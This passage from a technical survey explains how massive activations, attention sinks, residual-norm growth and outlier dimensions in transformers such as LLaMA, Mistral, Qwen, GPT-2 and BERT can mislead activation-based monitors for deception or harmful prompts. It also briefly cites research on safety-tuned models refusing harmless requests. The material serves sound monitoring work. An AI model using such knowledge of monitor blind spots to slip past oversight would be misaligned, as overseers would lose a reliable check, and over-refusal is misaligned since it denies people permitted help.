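The accounts are compatible if the direction s lies mostly along the gating dimension, since s · x is then roughly the value in that dimension. All three groups locate the source in an early feed-forward block and attribute the plateau to the residual sum. They also mostly agree on the layer. Mao and colleagues find the source in layer 5 of QwQ-32B, which Alibaba built on Qwen2.5-32B, and Shi and colleagues find it in layer 5 of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B.

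The clear exception is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Shi and colleagues put its emergence layer at 6, and at 7 in the instruction-tuned version, whereas Mao and colleagues find layer 2 in a DeepSeek model based on it. The difference may come from how each group identifies the layer, though neither tests this. Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward output with a value above 100 and more than ten times the median, while Shi and colleagues look at how much the first token grows from one layer to the next. An operator is better off measuring the layer directly than relying on a published number.

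### How normalization turns a spike into a sink

The step-up block gives two spike tokens values in the same ratio but of different size, and RMSNorm then removes the difference in size. If the second spike token's massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B have the same signs as the first token's, both tokens enter the next block as nearly the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of different spike tokens in this model varied before the step-up block, but their cosine similarities approached 1 after it.

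An attention head computes a key and a query for every token, and the weight one token gives another grows with the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key. A spike token's key depends on only a few rows of the key matrix, so it stays nearly the same from text to text and varies along only one or two directions. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token becomes a sink. No sink forms in heads where the queries are not closer to the spike token's key.

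This also fits a result from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. By their main score, the key matrix reads the massive dimensions almost as well as any others, while the value matrix reads them more weakly. That difference makes sense because a sink needs a recognizable key but has little information to pass on. However, a second measure in the same paper suggests that the key matrix also reads these dimensions weakly.

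Mao and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause the attention sink by overwriting the first token's gating value in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the layer after the step-up block, the first token normally receives 89% of the attention, averaged over heads and tokens. Setting its gating value to −7.5 or less reduced this share to about 46%. Part of that 46% is not a sink, because the first token of a ten-token sentence would receive 29% even if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The massive activations therefore seem to cause a large part of the sink in this layer.

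The same experiment weakens the claim that one dimension is in control. The share stayed near 89% for every gating value down to −2.5, a range that includes zero and the values of the ordinary tokens in the earlier example. The rest of the first token's vector must therefore contribute, either to the massive activations or directly to the sink.

Shi and colleagues already see a sink in the emergence layer. Attention runs before the feed-forward block there, so the massive activation of that layer cannot have caused the sink. They suggest that the first token already points in a fixed direction by then and that the amplifier makes this more pronounced. Sinks can also form without massive activations, so normalizing a spike is probably not the only way to produce a sink.

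### What a layer-by-layer log picks up

For the models in the first table, the logged norm or variance jumps in an early layer, stays high for many layers, and drops near the end on almost any input. Mao and colleagues found the same jump with random sequences, which have no meaning. In the ten-token example for LLaMA-2-7B, which assumes that ordinary tokens stay at a norm of 25.6, the average token norm rises from 25.6 to 418 at layer 2.

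A detector that picks the layer with the largest change is therefore likely to pick a step-up or step-down block. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) deliberately uses such a rule to locate the onset of massive activations, which it places at the largest layer-to-layer jump in the maximum size of the residual stream at the BOS token. In a Llama model, the dimensions responsible were 788, 1384 and 4062, the same three that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B by inspecting the weights. If an analyst applied the same rule to deceptive and honest answers, it could return this layer again, and the analyst might mistake it for the place where the model processes deception.

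The plateau can also make a confound look well supported. If a difference in punctuation separates harmful from harmless prompts by average norm at layer 2 of LLaMA-2-7B, it will still separate them at layer 30. All 29 of these layers contain the same few massive activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Logging each block's output instead of the running stream removes most of the plateau and leaves the artefact mainly in the step-up and step-down layers. The middle layers still have values two to three orders of magnitude below 2,600, or about 3 to 26, which is large beside a median of 0.2. Running the same statistic on random tokens provides another check. If a layer stands out there as much as it does on real prompts, the weights are enough to explain it.

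The drop near the end is less reliable than the early jump. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) describes a standard pre-norm model in which massive activations emerged after layer 7 and were still rising just before the output. Shi and colleagues report that massive activations reappear on the first token in the last two layers, but do not explain why. The step-down blocks might cause this, since a block has to produce an extreme value to cancel one. Even so, a monitor that reads only the last layer may still pick up massive activations.

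Some newer models have a different profile. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that replace most full-attention layers with linear attention, which needs less compute, and keep full attention only at intervals. In these models, massive activations peak just before each full-attention layer. In 1.3-billion-parameter models with full attention in every twelfth layer, the level between two peaks was 7% to 27% of the lower peak. With full attention in every third layer, it was 78% to 93%, which is close to the usual plateau.

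They found the same arrangement in twelve public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters, including the Qwen3.5 family. The positions of the peaks varied less than their heights. Qwen3.5 has three linear layers before each full-attention layer, which would put the peaks at the outputs of layers 3, 7, 11 and so on. An operator who excludes layers 7 and 35 because hidden-state size jumps and drops there in Qwen3-8B would miss most of the peaks in Qwen3.5.

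## Mistral, LLaMA-2-Chat and DeepSeek: sink tokens after the first position

In LLaMA-2-7B and several other models, massive activations also occur after the first token, so skipping that token is not enough to exclude them. Sun and colleagues sorted models into three groups by where massive activations occur. In LLaMA-2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token. In LLaMA-2-7B and its chat version, they also occur at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they can also occur at other delimiters and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". In LLaMA-2-70B, they occur at the numeral "2" only in some contexts, such as dates.

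Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PrefixQuant*, searched for tokens whose largest value was more than 64 times that of a typical token. In LLaMA-2-7B, a second outlier appeared early in the text, after the first token, but its position varied. The same word or mark could be an outlier near the beginning and an ordinary token further on, so a list of suspect words is not enough to find these tokens. They also list "the" and the full stop as frequent outlier tokens in LLaMA-2-13B, where Sun and colleagues found only the first token. The two groups used different thresholds, which may explain the disagreement.

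### A tokenizer setting that moves the spike

A single tokenizer option usually controls whether the software adds a BOS token. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) ran a short two-sentence example through several models without a BOS token, with one at the start, and with one inserted after the first full stop. The table lists the tokens that carried massive activations in the middle layers.

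| Model | No BOS token | BOS token first | BOS token after the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | first token, first full stop | BOS, first full stop | first token, first full stop |
| LLaMA-2-13B | first token | BOS | first token |
| Llama-3-8B | first token | BOS | first token, BOS |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | first full stop | BOS | first full stop, BOS |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | none | BOS | BOS |

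Without a BOS token, Mistral-7B's massive activations appear at the first full stop rather than at the first token. Adding a BOS token at the start makes the full stop's activations ordinary. Mixtral behaves the same way, but its massive activations are about ten times as large.

These results come from one short example, but larger samples show the same pattern. Peng and colleagues ran 1,024 texts of up to 64 tokens and measured the share of attention heads that gave the first position a weight above 0.3. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the share was 87% with a BOS token and below 2% without one. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the BOS token lowered the share only from 94% to 89%, and the entire drop occurred in the first two layers. These findings support Oh and colleagues over Sun and colleagues, who had listed the first token of Mistral-7B as a carrier.

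In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) swapped the BOS token with the token at position 16 in 100 Wikipedia texts. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the share of heads with a sink at the first position dropped from 98% to 17%, while the share at position 16 rose from zero to 64%. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first position kept its sink (92%) and position 16 gained one (76%). The 76% seems to contradict the table, where a late BOS token has no effect in LLaMA-2-7B, but Oh and colleagues placed that token after the first full stop. Many of the Wikipedia texts probably had no full stop in their first 15 tokens. The second spike may simply appear at the BOS token, a full stop or a line break, whichever comes first.

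Why Mistral depends on the BOS token is unclear. Peng and colleagues attribute it, without testing the idea, to sliding-window attention, which limits each token to a stretch of recent text that eventually excludes the BOS token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained with a BOS token always in first place lose their sink, and perform much worse, when the token is missing. Models trained without one form a sink at whatever token comes first. This difference in training cannot be the full explanation, because Llama models are also trained with the BOS token first and keep their sink without it. Mistral's prediction loss was also slightly lower without the BOS token in the test by Peng and colleagues (2.39 against 2.44). The results of Oh and colleagues suggest that the full stop may serve as the sink instead.

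The massive activations themselves still matter in Mistral. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) kept the BOS token but set the massive activations in Mistral-7B-v0.3 to zero, which raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.99 to about 26 million. Perplexity stayed at 4.99 when they instead set the activations to their averages, computed separately for the first position and for later positions because the values differ so much in size.

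A monitor that skips position 0 can create a difference that was not in the raw log. For example, suppose ordinary tokens in a 100-token text have a norm of 1 and a single sink token has a norm of 100. As in Mistral, the sink is the BOS token if there is one and the first full stop otherwise. The average norm is 1.99 without a BOS token and 1.98 with one. If the monitor skips position 0, the average is 2.00 without a BOS token and 1.00 with one. Two teams using this mask on the same text and model could therefore get averages that differ by a factor of two because only one of them included a BOS token.

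### Template tokens and secondary sinks

Chat templates, which wrap each message in special markers, are another source of spike tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* found that in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (which it calls DeepSeek-14B), the template tokens at positions 1 and 2 became sinks in the same early layer as the BOS token and remained sinks for as long. The paper calls all three primary sinks. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it found primary sinks at the first and eleventh tokens. The eleventh is presumably the first full stop or line break.

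DeepSeek-14B also had sinks at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 of a generated text. Up to layer 22 (the paper appears to number layers from zero), these tokens had the same norms as average tokens. After that layer, their norms closely followed the BOS token's, which was several orders of magnitude larger than normal. The paper calls such tokens secondary sinks. They attract less attention than the BOS token and last for 2 to 22 layers.

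The feed-forward block of layer 22 produces the change. In 75 of these tokens, the block's input had little similarity to the BOS direction, while its output was almost fully aligned with it. The larger the output's norm, the longer the sink lasted. Earlier layers seem to select the tokens. By layer 19, future sinks formed a cluster separate from other uninformative tokens, and replacing their vectors with an average vector in early layers often prevented them from becoming sinks.

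To find such tokens, the researchers compared every hidden state with that of the first token at the same layer and flagged any with a cosine similarity above 0.95. They had DeepSeek-14B write solutions to 30 problems from a 2024 maths competition and to 500 other maths problems, then fed the same texts to models from 11 families. The table shows the reported totals divided by the number of texts.

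| Model | Main layers of origin | Secondary sinks per text, 30 texts | Secondary sinks per text, 500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 14–19 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 12–14 | 2,290 | 229 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 22 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8–9 | 255 | 75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7–9 | 1,124 | 408 |

CodeLlama, Mathstral and the Qwen3 models below 4 billion parameters had none. Most of the affected tokens, such as line breaks, commas and single digits, carry little meaning.

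Every model read the same texts, so content cannot explain the gap between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-Math-7B. The paper attributes the gap to further training on mathematical data and suggests that secondary sinks support reasoning. That is possible, but the two models also use different settings for encoding position, and the counts don't measure whether the sinks help. The gap between the two columns may come mostly from length, if the competition problems led to longer solutions. In that case, an operator who compares hard questions with easy ones would see higher norms for the hard ones in the middle layers of these models, even with position 0 and the template masked.

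The 0.95 rule relies on the vectors of spike tokens being nearly parallel, so it works only if the first token is a spike token. In Mistral-7B without a BOS token, the reference vector would come from an ordinary word, so the rule would probably miss the full stop that carries the massive activations.

### Long runs of one word

Some large norms after the first position are worth detecting. Models told to repeat one word many times often break off into unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that the norm of the repeated tokens in LLaMA-2-7B rises with the number of repetitions until it is close to that of the BOS token.

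The cause is how the model detects a first token. That token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector (what an attention head copies from a token). Later tokens normally receive a weighted average of many value vectors. In the first layer, however, every copy of a repeated word has the same value vector, so averaging over the copies gives that same vector. The position encoding in these models doesn't change this, because it affects the attention weights but not the values. If ten other tokens precede 1,000 copies and the last copy spreads its attention evenly, the earlier text makes up only about 1% of the average. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run of copies gets longer, the last copy's representation converges to that of the word on its own.

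A few units of the step-up block, which the paper calls neurons, then respond as they would to a real first token. Yona and colleagues found one such neuron in LLaMA-1-7B and two each in LLaMA-2-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. The number of repetitions needed ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1-7B to 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To test whether the neurons cause the spike, they set the neurons' outputs to zero in LLaMA-2-7B and gave the model 1,200 repeats of the word pieces in "Another one bites the dust". The norms fell sharply for both the repeated tokens and the BOS token. Oh and colleagues had already found the same pairs in the three models with two neurons by ranking units by how strongly they respond to a BOS token, so the identification looks solid.

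Kiya and colleagues tested the unmixed output more directly. In ordinary text without a BOS token, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. In LLaMA-2-7B, the share of heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1% to 84%. Applying the change in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the share rose only from 4% to 15%.

They also ran sequences of 64 identical tokens with no preceding text. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position, but no position became a sink because attention spread over all of them. A monitor that finds spike tokens by looking for high attention would miss this case. When the researchers put a different word at the second or third position, only the tokens before it kept their massive activations. This explains why a run of identical tokens needs no minimum length at the start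 of an input but needs hundreds or thousands of copies after other text.

A mask that drops every token with a large norm, or every token aligned with the BOS state, would delete the repeated tokens and leave a log that looks normal, so the number of tokens removed is also worth logging. In LLaMA-2-7B, a count of two is routine, while several hundred suggests abnormal input. A threshold based on those counts would fail on Qwen3-32B, where an ordinary maths solution can contain over 1,000 secondary sinks. Abnormal input can also give a low count, since repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" produced no sinks in LLaMA-2.

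### Comparing prompts that differ in form

Any comparison between two sets of prompts should hold the BOS setting and the template fixed, because either can change how many spike tokens an input has. The paper on secondary sinks counted two primary sinks per text for DeepSeek-14B in its smaller set of problems and three in the larger one. The number of template tokens to exclude can therefore vary even within one model, so it should be measured. Prompts without a template would lack these extra spike tokens.

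System prompts matter even if the monitor logs only the user's message. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, if the system prompt contains the first full stop or line break, full stops in the user's message do not become outlier tokens. Chen and colleagues used this effect in the base model by placing a full stop and a line break before the text, which confined the outlier tokens to those two positions.

In the earlier LLaMA-2-7B figures, an ordinary token has a norm of 25.6 and the first full stop has a norm of about 933. If a 50-token message contains a full stop, and no full stop or line break comes before the message, its average norm is about 44. Adding a one-sentence system prompt lowers that average to 25.6, a 41% drop, even though the user's text is the same. A threshold calibrated without a system prompt would therefore be far too high for a deployed system that has one.

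Truncating a text at either end can change which sink tokens it contains. Software that drops the oldest tokens to fit a length limit leaves the text without a BOS token unless it adds a new one. In LLaMA-2-7B the new first token would then almost always become a spike token, but in Mistral-7B the spike would move to a full stop somewhere in the text. Cutting the end removes late sinks. For the DeepSeek-14B text with secondary sinks at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530, a log that stops at 2,000 tokens contains only the first of them, and one that runs to 10,000 contains all three.

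## GPT-2 XL: growth of the residual norm with depth

The size of a hidden state depends on its layer, even after a monitor removes every spike token. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions. Through most of the network, the norm of an ordinary token's hidden state grows by about 4.5% per layer. At that rate, the norm would be 8.3 times as large after 48 layers, and the variance 68 times as large.

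The growth rate comes from dozens of short texts, most of which GPT-4 wrote to resemble GPT-2's training data. It describes layers 5 to 41, where the norm grows almost exponentially and rises 4.9-fold. The norm grows faster in the first few layers, so the eightfold figure is an extrapolation. The measuring software also rewrites the weights so that each residual vector has zero mean across its 1,600 dimensions, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The norm is then exactly 40 times the standard deviation, because 40 is the square root of the number of dimensions.

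The averages exclude position 0, which holds an end-of-text token used as a BOS token. Its norm rises much more steeply than the other tokens' norms, levels off, and falls after layer 35, as expected of a spike token. Including it would have mixed that rise and fall with the steady growth of the other tokens.

Most other GPT-2 models, and Meta's OPT models, also show long stretches of exponential growth. GPT-2 small grows faster than exponentially. The norm falls in the last two layers of some EleutherAI models, including some in the Pythia series. Pythia's tokenizer and output matrix differ from OPT's, which might explain the fall, but this is only a guess.

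### How much length an update adds

The earlier formula for the squared norm after an update, ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² + 2h·u, is easier to use in relative terms. Let r be the length of the update relative to the stream, and c the cosine of the angle between them. Then

(new norm / old norm)² = 1 + 2rc + r²

The norm therefore grows whenever c is above −r/2. For example, an update one-tenth as long as the residual vector shortens that vector only if their cosine is below −0.05.

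The residual norm grows in proportion to the number of updates if they all have the same length and direction, but only as the square root of that number if they are independent. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter et al., 2025) derives the square-root growth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) likewise derives that the output variance of pre-norm transformers, which scales as the square of the norm, grows linearly with depth.

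The norm grows exponentially only if the updates grow with the stream, so that r and c stay roughly constant. Each layer then multiplies the norm by the same factor, which is √(1 + r²) for orthogonal updates and 1 + r for aligned ones. The table compares these cases with GPT-2 XL.

| Updates | Growth from layer 5 to 6 | Growth from layer 40 to 41 | Total growth, layers 5 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
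| Fixed size, independent | 9.5% | 1.2% | 2.9× |
| Fixed size, all in one direction | 20% | 2.5% | 8.2× |
| 10% of the stream, orthogonal to it | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.2× |
| 10% of the stream, aligned with it | 10% | 10% | 31× |
| GPT-2 XL | about 4.5% | about 4.5% | 4.9× |

If every update had the same size, the norm's growth would slow sharply with depth, which does not fit GPT-2 XL. Comparing only the two ends of the network could hide this mismatch, because 48 independent updates of equal size give a norm 6.9 times that of the first update, not far from the overall growth of 8.3 times.

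Steady norm growth of 4.5% per layer also constrains the size of the updates. An update fully aligned with the stream would need to be 4.5% of the stream's length, and an orthogonal one 30%. In GPT-2 XL, the norm grows far more than it would if the block outputs were uncorrelated with the stream, so the updates must point partly along it. For example, an update 10% as long as the stream would need a cosine similarity of about 0.41 with it to produce 4.5% growth.

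### Why later layers write larger updates

Each block normalizes its input, so a larger residual norm does not by itself make the block's output larger. Outputs could still grow with depth if the weights of later layers produce larger outputs from the same input, or if some property that survives normalization, such as the number of distinct features in the vector, increases with depth.

Random vectors with the same statistics at every layer help separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the inputs. Given these vectors, the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL still produce outputs whose norm grows by about 4.5% a layer between layers 30 and 43. In the attention blocks, the norms of the combined value and output matrices, which determine what each head copies and writes to the stream, grow at about the same rate as the norm of the actual attention output. A large part of the growth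 therefore seems to come from the weights, so an operator should expect it on almost any text.

Only the growth rate matches. For random vectors, the attention matrices give outputs about five times too large, and about four times as many feed-forward units activate as for real hidden states. The norms of the feed-forward weight matrices grow much too slowly to explain the outputs, but the share of active units rises exponentially between about layers 5 and 20, even for random input.

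Training may produce this pattern because old content is easier to outweigh than to cancel. To cancel a vector in the stream, a later block has to add its exact opposite, but normalization has removed the information about its length. If each layer writes slightly larger updates than the one before, old content shrinks relative to new content. At 4.5% growth per layer, content that later layers do not reinforce loses half its relative size in about 16 layers.

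The learned gains of the normalization layers could supply the exponential increase in weight size with little penalty, because training often exempts them from weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Weights that aren't exempt would have to improve predictions enough to justify a growing penalty. Franke and colleagues suspect that the gains also explain why deeper layers came to have larger input norms in a 0.5-billion-parameter GPT model they trained on 10 billion tokens.

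The growth could also be a by-product of training rather than something useful. Quantities that are transformed repeatedly often grow or shrink exponentially, as gradients do in some deep networks. However, a pre-norm model has a direct path from every block to the output, which largely prevents vanishing gradients, and it is unclear why this mechanism would give such a steady rate. Another possible cause is that gradient descent changes the last layers most, but a toy simulation of this idea did not produce an exponential curve.

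A more serious difficulty is that models do cancel old content. The step-down blocks described earlier remove massive activations near the end of the network, but this is fairly easy to reconcile with the explanation because the first token can attend only to itself, which makes its length predictable. Cancellation in ordinary tokens is harder to reconcile. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B write updates with a negative cosine to the stream, and interprets this as erasing. As the recursion shows, the stream can still grow if the cosine is only slightly negative. So it is plausible that exact deletion is difficult, but not that blocks rarely oppose what is already in the stream.

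Figliolia and Millidge add that a block can scale its output to the residual stream's norm only on average over tokens, because it does not receive each token's norm. They built a model that controls the size of each update relative to the stream. It reached a lower training loss than standard transformers, with the largest gains in the deepest models. This suggests that later layers benefit from being able to outweigh earlier ones, but it does not show that GPT-2 XL's norm grows for that reason.

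### Growth in other models

The total increase varies a lot between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers analysed. It also gives growth factors per layer, but these are unsafe to extrapolate because they do not multiply to the totals. At the stated factor of 1.326 per layer, Qwen3-8B-Base would reach 4.4 after just over five of its 36 layers.

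In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a much larger increase, with the mean norm in Llama-3.2-1B rising from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. But the released model has only 16 layers. They may have counted its 32 attention and MLP blocks separately, or the numbers may belong to the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, which they also studied. A hundredfold increase is 16% per step over 31 steps but 36% over 15, so the figure cannot be used as a growth rate until someone repeats the measurement. Their derivation also gives √(1 + r²) as the growth factor for aligned updates, but that is the factor for orthogonal updates.

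Residual-norm growth depends on both the model's depth and its training. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained pre-norm models that differed only in number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that variance at the last layer rose with depth. A last-layer threshold set on a shallow model would therefore be too low for a deeper model of the same design.

Some designs limit the growth directly. *LayerRoPE* describes one method that multiplies the normalized input of each block by 1/√(ℓ + 1), where ℓ is the layer number, and another that normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. An operator cannot assume that the residual norm in such a model grows as it does in GPT-2 XL.

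The size of an update relative to the stream also changes with depth. *ResiDual* (2023) shows that if updates are independent and fixed in size, the change in the normalized state shrinks as 1/√k at layer k, so layer 40 changes it half as much as layer 10. By contrast, when Csordás and colleagues measured relative update size in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems, it was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially in the attention blocks, and rose again in the last few layers. The cosine between the updates and the stream turned from negative to positive at about the same depth as the drop.

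They found a similar drop in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. The later layers of the Qwen3 models were steadier, especially in the 14B version. In Qwen3-32B, the early layers contributed less than the late ones.

A layer's update can affect the model's output even when it is small relative to the residual. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on what later layers computed, but affected the predicted next token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. A monitor that gives less weight to layers with small relative updates could therefore miss changes that affect the prediction.

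### Equal changes at different layers

Suppose an ordinary token in GPT-2 XL has a norm of 40 at layer 5, which corresponds to a variance of 1 per coordinate. If the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, it reaches 195 by layer 41. A property of the text that raises the norm by 10% at both layers would then add 4 at layer 5 and 19.5 at layer 41.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | 40 | 195 |
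| Increase in norm | 4.0 | 19.5 |
| Usual variance | 1.0 | 23.8 |
| Increase in variance | 0.21 | 5.0 |
| Increase in the natural logarithm of the norm | 0.095 | 0.095 |

An analyst who compares raw variances would find the late change 24 times as large as the early one and might conclude that the model processes this property near the end of the network. Using a single alarm threshold for all layers causes the same problem. An alarm that goes off when the norm rises by 10 units requires a 25% rise at layer 5 but only a 5% rise at layer 41.

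Equal raw changes are misleading in the opposite way. An update of length 4 at a right angle to the residual stream rotates it by 5.7 degrees at layer 5 and by 1.2 degrees at layer 41. Later blocks take the normalized vector as input, so the change at layer 5 alters their input about five times as much as the change at layer 41.

Averaging over layers hides this problem. The table shows how much each quarter of the network contributes to the average if the residual norm grows by 4.5% at each of the 48 layers.

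| Layers | Share of the average norm | Share of the average variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 10% | 3% |
| 13–24 | 16% | 8% |
| 25–36 | 28% | 23% |
| 37–48 | 47% | 66% |

If the norm rises by 10% in each of the first 12 layers, the average norm rises by 1% and the average variance by 0.6%. The same rise in each of the last 12 layers raises the average norm by 4.7% and the average variance by 14%. A 10% rise in the first 12 layers and a 2% fall in the last 12 would leave the average norm almost unchanged, so neither change would be noticeable in the log.

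Methods based on directions instead of sizes can have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues studied why models fine-tuned on safety data refuse harmless requests. They pooled the final-token hidden states of all layers, subtracted one overall mean, and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance. In three Llama models, the vectors spread outward with depth along a smooth path, which the researchers took as evidence of structure in how representations develop.

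Norm growth alone could account for much of that spread. A vector ten times as long also adds about a hundred times as much to the sum of squares, so the directions the analysis finds depend mostly on the late layers. When Liu and colleagues compare safety prompts with general prompts at the same layer, growth with depth is no longer a direct confound. But they compare them along a direction that mostly reflects the late layers, so they may miss differences specific to earlier ones.

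Taking logarithms, or dividing each layer's value by its usual value at that layer, puts the layers on a comparable scale but does not make them independent evidence. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) averaged the hidden states of each of 10,000 web passages over its tokens. For every pair of layers, they then compared how the passages differed from one another at the two layers. They combined these similarities into an effective depth for each of sixteen open models, which equals the number of layers L if the layers are unrelated and one if they are all alike.

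Each layer receives the sum of all earlier updates, so even orthogonal updates of equal size give an effective depth of only 2L/(L + 1), which is always below two. In fifteen of the sixteen models, effective depth was 20% to 44% below that value, largely because the updates are correlated. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, also fell below it once Gahtan and colleagues normalized each token before averaging. In the models with at least 7 billion parameters, which have 32 to 64 layers, effective depth ranged from 1.15 to 2.30.

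They caution that a low value does not mean the layers do nothing. But when the value is low, a monitor that averages hidden states over tokens may get only one or two independent observations from dozens of layers that show the same difference between two sets of texts. Rescaling whole layers cannot change this, because the similarity measure does not depend on a layer's overall scale.

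## BERT and GPT-2: outlier dimensions in similarity scores

Rescaling a whole layer leaves the proportions between its dimensions unchanged, so a dimension that is far larger than the rest stays that way. This matters for monitors that compare a hidden state with a stored reference vector, such as the average hidden state of known harmful prompts. These monitors usually use cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the lengths of the two vectors. In BERT and GPT-2, one to three outlier dimensions out of 768 can contribute most of the cosine similarity.

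Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed this by splitting the cosine into one term per dimension:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text, averaged each dimension's term in the cosine similarity over the pairs, and divided that by the average cosine to get the dimension's share. They did this for every layer of the 12-layer versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and XLNet. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector. The table shows the layer with the highest average cosine in each model.

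| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the top dimension | Share from the top three | Variance explained without the top dimension | Variance explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |
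| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

For the last two columns, they recalculated every cosine without the top dimensions and measured how much of the variance in the original scores the new scores explained. In BERT's layer 11, removing a single dimension almost completely changes which pairs of tokens look similar.

A dimension can supply much of the average cosine similarity but have little effect on how the scores rank. If its value is large and the same at every token, it raises every score by nearly the same amount and hardly reorders them, whereas a dimension that varies a lot from token to token does change the order. In GPT-2's last layer, the top dimension supplies 76% of the average cosine, yet the remaining dimensions explain 82% of the variance.

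### Two unrelated vectors that score 0.99

Suppose two vectors are u = (20, 1, −1, 1, 1) and v = (20, 1, 1, −1, 1). Their last four values are unrelated, since the products (1, −1, −1 and 1) add up to zero. But the cosine of the full vectors is 400/404, or 0.99, and all of it comes from the first dimension. If the last four values of v were the negatives of those in u, the cosine would still be 0.98. When the last four values are this small, the cosine can only fall between 0.98 and 1.

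In a real model, the large value can be less dominant and still strongly affect the cosine. If two 768-dimensional vectors share one value m, and their other values are independent with a root mean square of 1, the cosine is about m²/(m² + 767). It passes 0.5 when m reaches 28.

Subtracting the first dimension's average of 20 fixes the example, because the cosine drops to zero. Subtraction is not enough if the dimension varies between vectors. If u has 23 there and v has 17, subtraction leaves 3 and −3, and the cosine becomes −0.69, so the first dimension still dominates the result. Per-dimension standardization also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. If that is 3 for the first dimension and 1 for the others, the cosine is −0.2.

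Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections against human similarity ratings for 4,577 pairs of words. Standardization brought the cosine scores closer to the ratings in nearly every layer of all four transformers, except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone improved the scores little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the largest dimensions vary most. They plot these gains instead of tabulating them, but later work on related corrections reports numbers.

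*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) used XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, to match sentences in 36 languages with their English translations by cosine similarity.

| Change to the sentence vectors | Average cosine of random pairs | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 50.4% |
| Dimension 588 set to zero | not reported | 53.0% |
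| 18 large dimensions set to zero | 0.47 | 60.1% |
| Whitening | about 0 | 70.0% |

Whitening standardizes the dimensions and also removes the correlations between them. Dimension 588 contributes 0.77 of the average cosine of 0.92, but removing it adds less than three points of accuracy, as one would expect of a nearly constant dimension.

Timkey and van Schijndel attribute the high similarity of random tokens to a few dimensions. In their models, removing five dimensions lowered the average cosine to 0.25 or less in every layer. This explanation only partly fits XLM-R's sentence vectors, where removing 18 dimensions still left an average of 0.47, so some of the similarity there is spread over many dimensions.

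The effect of standardization on the ranking depends on the text as well as the model. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared cosine scores for noun compounds before and after standardization. In LLaMA-2, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.96 for natural English sentences but 0.65 for neutral ones.

### Why masking tokens does not help

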